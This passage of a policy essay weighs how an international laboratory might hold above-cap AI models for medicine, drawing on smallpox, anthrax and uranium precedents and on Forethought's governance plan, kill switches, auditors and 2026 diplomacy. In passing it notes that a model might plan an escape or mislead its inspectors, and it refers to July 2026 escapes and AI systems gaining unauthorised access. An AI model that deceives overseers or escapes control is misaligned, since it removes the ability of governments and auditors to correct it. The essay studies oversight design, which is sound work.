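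The rules did less to prevent accidents. In June 2014 CDC staff failed to kill anthrax bacteria properly before moving samples to a less secure laboratory, and exposed 75 colleagues, none of whom fell ill. Two expert committees then recommended 33 actions. Haines and Gronvall found that by 2022 the government had not carried out six of them and had only partly carried out another 11. One missing measure was a system for reporting accidents without fear of punishment, like the one American pilots use.

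The later rules also seem to have made research more expensive. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws and found that the cost per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act*. The rules may not explain the whole increase, because the government was also spending much more on biodefence, and a new secure laboratory costs a lot before it produces any papers. The field still grew, with more papers and more new authors. Heavy vetting evidently didn't drive scientists away when it came with generous funding, but a medical exception might not come with such funding.

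### Enriched uranium for reactors and scans

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share by removing other atoms, and uranium at 20% or more counts as highly enriched. The table starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven of which are uranium-235, and assumes none of the seven are lost.

| Share of uranium-235 | Where people use or hold it | Atoms left of the original 1,000 |
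|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 1,000 |
| 4% | Fuel for power stations | 175 |
| 20% | The boundary of high enrichment | 35 |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stock in 2025 | 12 |
| 90% | Weapons, and some research reactors | 8 |

From the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union supplied research reactors to dozens of countries. Many ran on highly enriched uranium, because it lets a small core produce an intense stream of neutrons. Producers also used the uranium to make molybdenum-99, which decays into an isotope that doctors use in tens of millions of scans a year. Half of the molybdenum-99 decays in under three days, so hospitals can't stockpile it, and a sudden ban on the uranium would have stopped many scans within weeks.

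The supplier governments decided who could have the uranium, and international inspectors checked that it stayed where it was supposed to be. Iraq still started a secret crash programme in 1990 to turn its inspected reactor fuel into a bomb, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

The United States had begun looking for a substitute in 1978. Uranium enriched to just under 20% has about a fifth as much uranium-235 per gram as the 93% material it replaces, so engineers had to develop denser fuels that would fit existing reactors. A 1992 law then allowed exports of highly enriched uranium only if no low-enriched alternative would work, the buyer promised to switch once one existed, and the United States was actively developing one.

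Isotope producers resisted, since switching would cost them money without improving their product. In 2005 Congress relaxed the conditions for producers in five countries. Four years later the US National Academies concluded that conversion was feasible and would raise most producers' costs by less than 10%. Congress changed course in 2012, funding production without highly enriched uranium and setting a date for ending exports of it to isotope makers. From 2013 Medicare, the American public insurer, also paid hospitals an extra $10 for each dose made without it. The export ban took effect in January 2022, after the government postponed it by two years because supplies were short. The last large Western producer, in Belgium, completed its conversion in 2023.

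So patients kept their scans and the exception for isotopes mostly ended, although this took 45 years from the start of the research. A few powerful research reactors still use highly enriched uranium. One, near Munich, opened in 2004 on the understanding that it would convert by the end of 2010, but more than a decade later it still had no suitable fuel to convert to.

An AI exception could copy the 1992 conditions. A hospital group might use an above-cap model to predict whether drugs will damage the liver, as long as no permitted tool does this well enough and the group agrees to switch when one does. Part of the fee for the model could pay for developing a permitted replacement. This funding should come with a deadline for switching, because isotope producers moved slowly while they were allowed to continue and had little reason to stop.

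Substitution would work best for narrow tasks. Molybdenum-99 is the same whichever type of uranium it is made from, so a hospital could easily tell whether the substitute was good enough. No single tool replaces a general model that reads papers, plans experiments and writes code, so the institution would have to find a substitute for each use separately, and some uses might never have one.

### Civil nuclear energy under Article IV

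The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The members without weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. No committee decides which countries may have a reactor, though suppliers can refuse to sell one.

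The benefit is large, since nuclear power produces about 9% of the world's electricity. But the treaty doesn't limit how far a country may enrich uranium or how much it may keep. A plant that makes fuel for power stations has already removed more than four-fifths of the atoms a weapon-maker would want to remove (see table), and the same machines can remove the rest.

A country can therefore come close to a weapon while inspectors watch. Japan has more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, enough for about a thousand weapons by the IAEA's count of eight kilograms each, although it has kept its promise not to build any. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. This contained some 264 kilograms of uranium-235, about ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA considers enough for a weapon. Inspectors had been reporting the growth of that stock for four years,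 which gave governments plenty of warning, but they had no power to stop the enrichment.

A member can also leave the treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Governments have tried to fix these weaknesses without rewriting Article IV. After inspectors discovered in 1991 how much Iraq had hidden, the IAEA drafted an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to places a country hasn't declared, but countries may decline to sign it. The IAEA also keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails, so that they have less reason to build enrichment plants. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment altogether, and it now runs four large reactors on imported fuel.

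A right to "peaceful AI" would probably cause more trouble than Article IV has. Reactor fuel has to be enriched further before it can be used in a weapon, which takes time and may alert inspectors, but a country that holds a general medical model may only have to remove its safeguards to misuse it. An AI treaty should therefore follow the example of the fuel reserve and promise members reliable use of a hosted model, without any right to train or hold one.

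### Which lessons apply to models?

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, so if a country secretly removes ten kilograms, they can find that ten kilograms are missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Pathogens are in between, because a thief takes physical material but needs only a speck to grow more. Nuclear accounting is therefore a good guide for tracking chips but a poor one for tracking weights.

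A stolen model would also be harder to trace than the anthrax spores. Investigators linked the spores to one flask by the distinctive mixture of mutations in its contents. Copies of a model are identical unless the host makes small changes to each one, and a thief could obscure those changes by training the model a little more.

Once methods spread, they are hard to withdraw, in both smallpox research and AI. Scientists have published the genomes of about 50 smallpox samples, and a team reported in 2018 that it had built horsepox, a related virus, from synthetic DNA. Destroying the two official smallpox stocks would have removed much more of the danger in 1999 than it would now. Deleting an above-cap model would likewise remove less of the danger as training methods spread. A laboratory that intends to delete a model should do so while outsiders still can't build their own.

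The smallpox inspections suggest that inspection works for guards, locks and air filters, but they don't show that inspectors could declare a model safe. WHO usually visits a repository after staff have shut it down and decontaminated it, when inspectors can reach areas that are normally closed. Inspectors would learn little about how a model will act while it is switched off. Although smallpox can spread without anyone's help, it can't plan an escape or mislead the people studying it, as a model might.

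WHO's committee also has a much easier job than an AI committee would. It assessed only ten project proposals in 2018, while a general model might have tens of thousands of users with unrelated projects. The select agent programme is closer in scale, with more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people at the end of 2012. But it regulates a fixed list of organisms, and nobody could list everything a general model can do.

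An AI committee could still borrow a question from WHO, which asked its advisers in 2018 whether each kind of research still needed live virus. Most thought it was no longer needed for new vaccines, beyond the studies already approved, but was still needed for new antiviral drugs. They disagreed about diagnostic tests. An AI committee could ask whether toxicity prediction, trial planning or diagnosis still needed an above-cap model, and close the exception for each field that didn't, without examining every user's project.

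Forgotten copies of an AI model are at least as worrying as forgotten vials of smallpox, because a company may have backups, test versions and copies on a contractor's computers. Governments should require an inventory before a cap takes effect, and let people who find a copy later report it without punishment. Otherwise an employee who finds an old model on a disk may decide it's safer to say nothing.

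A fixed end date would help too, but only if each renewal sets a new one. The smallpox repositories had deadlines in 1999 and 2002 for destroying the virus. Since then they have had only reviews, which can end without a decision on whether to destroy it. Permission to hold an above-cap model should expire on a set date unless governments vote to extend it.

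## Who would control the institution, and could states agree on it?

If permission to hold an above-cap model expires unless governments vote to extend it, somebody has to decide which governments vote and how many votes each gets. Those governments would control the strongest AI in the world while the permission lasted, and they might want to use it for much more than medicine.

### Other uses for a medical model

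A general model that can read medical papers, write code and plan experiments can also search a rival's computers for weaknesses or help plan a military campaign. The laboratory's director would only have to switch off the filters that block such requests. A company that used its model this way today would have competitors a few months behind it, but under a cap nobody else could legally catch up.

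The laboratory would also have economic power. Drug companies would send it their unpatented molecules, so its staff would learn before investors did which ones were likely to fail. Someone could trade on that knowledge, or a government could pass it to its own companies. Political misuse might be the hardest to notice, because a model sorting the messages of a president's opponents uses computing power in much the same way as one sorting scientific papers.

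Everyone else would depend on whoever controlled the institution. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that in June 2026 the European Union had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency when an American order led Anthropic to switch the model off. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) warns mid-sized countries that foreign suppliers could restrict their service or withhold the best capabilities, and suggests that they pool their computing power and talent to build competitive models themselves. A cap would make building those models illegal, so a country worried about losing access would want a say in the institution before it accepted the cap.

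### Writing "science and medicine" into a charter

A charter could forbid military, intelligence and police work, and research on AI itself. A charter that listed the permitted services, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic, would be easier to enforce than one that permitted "medical research" in general. Inspectors from several member countries could then compare a sample of the laboratory's logs with the list.

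Governments can widen an institution's purpose without amending its founding treaty. The European Space Agency's convention, signed in 1975, limits the agency to "exclusively peaceful purposes", but its members have come to read this as allowing satellites that serve security and defence. Governments could stretch "medicine" in the same way. A vaccine against an engineered virus is medicine, but to design one, scientists may have to predict what an enemy would build. An army might reasonably pay for that work, and after a few years the laboratory might depend on the army's money.

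Other laws can also override a promise. In 2020 Singapore's government promised to use data from its TraceTogether app only for COVID-19 contact tracing. The following January, a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under ordinary criminal procedure. Parliament then limited police use to serious crimes, which still went beyond the original promise. A host government might likewise have emergency powers to take over a data centre. The charter would have to take precedence over those powers, and legislatures may be reluctant to agree to that.

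The amendment rule could at least make it harder to widen the institution's purpose than to narrow it. For instance, adding a new use might require every member's consent, while a third of members could suspend an existing one. This would make it difficult to add a harmless field such as crop science, but that drawback seems acceptable because a country that has given up its own AI industry for the sake of medicine can't easily leave if the purpose changes.

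### Forethought's project

The most detailed plan for dividing control is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The project would hire one or more AI companies, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and eventually build superintelligence. This goes far beyond a medical exception, but a narrower laboratory could use the same rules on control.

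The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out to improve the chances that China will join later. Other countries and very large companies could buy a share. Forethought concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give anyone besides one country real influence.

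The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that follow the rules on training and don't attack members. Later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none.

The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions on its own. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. To pass a major decision, the United States would have to persuade at least five other founders, and any four founders could block it.

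The two-thirds vote could be a weak check. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only equity that carries votes, the American share would be 52/77, or 67.5%, which is just enough. The founders' agreement would then be the only constraint on the United States. The other eight are all American allies or close partners, so four of them might not block something a president badly wanted.

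Forethought adds physical safeguards for this reason. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. But the weights have to be unlocked for the model to run, and a host country could seize the data centre then. The other founders would have to use the kill switches before the host disabled them.

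The draft treaty's compute cap would let members train a model above 10^27 FLOP only if the project approved and overseers could verify that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. A hospital group could presumably apply to train a large medical model under this rule without joining the central project.

### Why one project?

Forethought prefers a single project mainly because a project without competitors could slow down. It thinks even the ability to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable while AI was rapidly improving itself. Competing companies would find it harder to pause and might protect their model weights less well than a government-backed project would. A project run by the United States alone could also slow down, but it would leave one country in control of superintelligence. A project run by the United Nations would be more legitimate,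 but Forethought considers it less feasible, expects it to require more concessions to authoritarian governments, and fears deadlock in the Security Council.

The paper acknowledges that an international project might be slow, incompetent or easier to spy on, and that centralised power invites abuse. Leaving China out could also cause the race that the project is meant to prevent.

Building larger models sooner to be able to slow down later involves some tension. Forethought accepts this tradeoff because it values control more than delay. The tradeoff makes little sense for a medical laboratory under an effective cap, since the law would already keep competitors behind.

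The project's nickname is "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Countries that fear an American majority can take some hope from Intelsat's history. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any one member to 40% of the votes on the governing board. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival, Intersputnik.

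Forethought's draft also calls for a permanent agreement within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's other members could bargain for a larger share partly because they might one day launch satellites themselves. But members of the new institution that had stopped training large models would have much less to bargain with, so they should insist on settling the final voting rules at the start.

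### How many states should be able to stop it?

A multi-sovereign design would give the other members more power. In this design, an international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing in a few remote sites and coordinate AI development there. Its executive would resemble the High Authority that ran the European Coal and Steel Community in the 1950s. It could use its strongest models only for limited purposes, such as developing safe AI and improving defences against misuse. If enough members wanted a halt, they could switch off the computers without the executive's consent. The suggested threshold is around 30% of members, though it might be higher.

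Requiring several members to agree seems wiser than letting any one member stop the work. Suppose that each of nine members has an independent 2% chance each year of using its switch for a bad reason, such as a trade dispute. If one member were enough, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17% a year. If three had to agree, it would be about 0.06%. The second figure is too low, because several countries often quarrel with the same government at once, but the difference is still large.

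The threshold also means that if only two members recognise a real danger, they can't stop it. The others may be reluctant to listen while they are receiving medicines from the laboratory. Separate switches for training and for answering hospitals' questions would help, because a minority could then halt a worrying training run without interrupting anyone's care.

Under the design, a country with the capability could attack the site as a last resort, which is one reason to build in remote areas. The threat would be dangerous to carry out and hard to believe if the site were in the United States or China. A medical laboratory would be better located in a country that other members could pressure by ordinary means.

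### Spreading the expertise

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Tech Policy Press), Komaitis (2026) doubts that a single global institution is the right model. No organisation runs the Internet, he notes, and separate bodies look after its technical standards and its addresses. After the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the network in 1988, a new centre began coordinating responses to such attacks, but it never became a world authority. Similar teams appeared in many countries, and since 1990 they have shared what they learn through a common forum.

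He would build up national and regional AI testing institutes in the same way, and have them use comparable methods. A researcher in Nairobi may notice a problem with language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses. Governments would also depend less on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies.

This argument is good for testing but weak for holding the model. Ten institutes can test one hosted model, whereas giving each institute a copy of the weights would give thieves ten targets. A network of experts also can't stop a training run unless a law gives somebody that power. Komaitis accepts that AI is much more concentrated than the Internet and that not every country needs a frontier laboratory. An exclusive laboratory with examiners from many countries would preserve most of what he wants.

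### Who gets the medicines?

Forethought's list of major decisions doesn't include research priorities, so by default the United States could choose which diseases the project studied first. Profits would go to investors in proportion to their shares, which would favour research on diseases whose patients can pay. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa, but a cure for it would probably earn much less than a better obesity drug.

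A medical charter could reserve part of the computing power and divide it among diseases according to how much illness and death each causes. The multi-sovereign design similarly sets quotas that reflect countries' populations and needs. Dividing computing power by illness and death would leave little for rare diseases, so the laboratory would need to reserve another share for them.

Under Forethought's plan, the project would own its models and the patents on its work, and passing those rights to a company would be a major decision. Ownership is harder to settle when an outside university uses the model to find a drug, because the university would expect to own the patent. The laboratory could agree to this on condition that the university license the drug cheaply in poorer countries. The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010, already arranges such licences with drug companies.

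Countries that didn't join but remained in good standing would receive cheap, restricted access to the models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Together they would also get 10% of the profits, half divided equally among countries and half by population. If the project made $100 billion in profit and 190 countries qualified, each would get about $26 million from the equal half. Kenya, with about 0.7% of the world's people, would get another $35 million, bringing its total to about a dollar per Kenyan. The United States would receive roughly $150 per American, but it would have put up more than half of the money.

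Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. If that included medicines designed by AI, patients would suffer for their governments' decisions. The same might happen under MAGIC, which promises cures to its members. A laboratory could avoid this by supplying medicines to everyone and rewarding cooperation with profits, chips and votes, but countries would then have less reason to join.

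Poorer countries may have some bargaining power even though they lack chips. Around 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a dangerous bird flu virus with WHO, because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 WHO's members agreed that manufacturers receiving such samples should promise some vaccines or other benefits in return. A medical AI laboratory would need patients' records and places to run trials, and countries could set similar conditions for providing them.

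### What outside auditors can do now

Voting rights are of little use to governments that don't know what is happening inside the laboratory. AI companies began trying a possible remedy in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.

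OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, as *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. These commitments come from a voluntary accord signed in September, so the auditors' rights will probably depend on each company's contract.

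| Auditors | What they can see | What they can publish | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About as much as the company's own risk teams | Their findings, after redactions in set categories such as customer data and model architecture | None announced |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each organisation's agreed scope | Their findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | None announced |
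| Auditors under the White House accord | Probably what each contract allows | Probably what each contract allows | None announced |

Anthropic compared METR's researchers to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff, too many personal connections to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

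Its first results, published on 5 November, give some reason to think it can be independent anyway. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But it concludes that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic did let METR disclose the redactions, which many auditors' clients would not allow.

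Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of OpenAI's July incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss of control are still too vague to verify. Auditors therefore have to produce new evidence, and other scientists need to see it to judge whether the investigation was done well.

An exclusive laboratory couldn't fully follow this advice, because some of the evidence would reveal its training methods. It could instead show all the evidence to examiners appointed by several governments and publish their conclusions, including any disagreements. Those examiners should also be able to halt a training run until the members vote, a power that none of the present auditors seems to have.

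### What governments agreed in 2026

In September 2026 a mostly European group of governments called for stronger controls on frontier AI in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards, help verify them and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but nobody would be required to stop when that happened.

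Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission among the signatories to the Dutch government's call on 22 September. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not signed. More than 30 countries had signed by mid-October, according to Komaitis. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls world leaders made that week but wrote that the situation required practical solutions.

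Supporters of the Paris Call of 9 November promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined, but the text set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. Neither the United States nor China signed.

In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. A channel for reporting incidents could be useful in a crisis, but it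 is a much smaller commitment than letting foreign inspectors count chips.

In July, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all wanted a single American-led body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). By September, the companies were planning to start their own "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" without government oversight, because a draft executive order had failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. The authority would set testing standards and certify auditors, but its enforcement powers were undecided (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

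None of these initiatives caps compute or reserves above-cap models for a laboratory. They mostly assume that companies will keep building models and that somebody else will check the results.

Supporters of a shared laboratory must also overcome American reluctance. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that at the 2026 G7 summit the United States opposed multilateral agreements that could weaken its industrial advantage. Forethought thinks other countries could apply pressure, for example by threatening to withhold the Dutch machines needed to make advanced chips, but that such threats look unlikely unless governments come to believe that AGI is near.

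The voting rules are another obstacle to agreement. Giving the United States 52% of the votes might persuade it to join, but would give China a good reason to stay out. A multi-sovereign design might suit China better, but it would require the United States to let a minority of other countries switch off its most valuable computers. The MIRI draft gives both the United States and China a veto. That may be the easiest arrangement for both to accept, but either could then block a medical exception that the rest of the world wanted.

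Forethought wants a plan ready in case an event suddenly changes political opinion. The escapes of July 2026 were a small event of this kind, and the September call mentions AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. Governments responded by asking for tests and auditors. They would probably accept a cap only after a much worse incident, and would then have to negotiate the laboratory's charter in a hurry.
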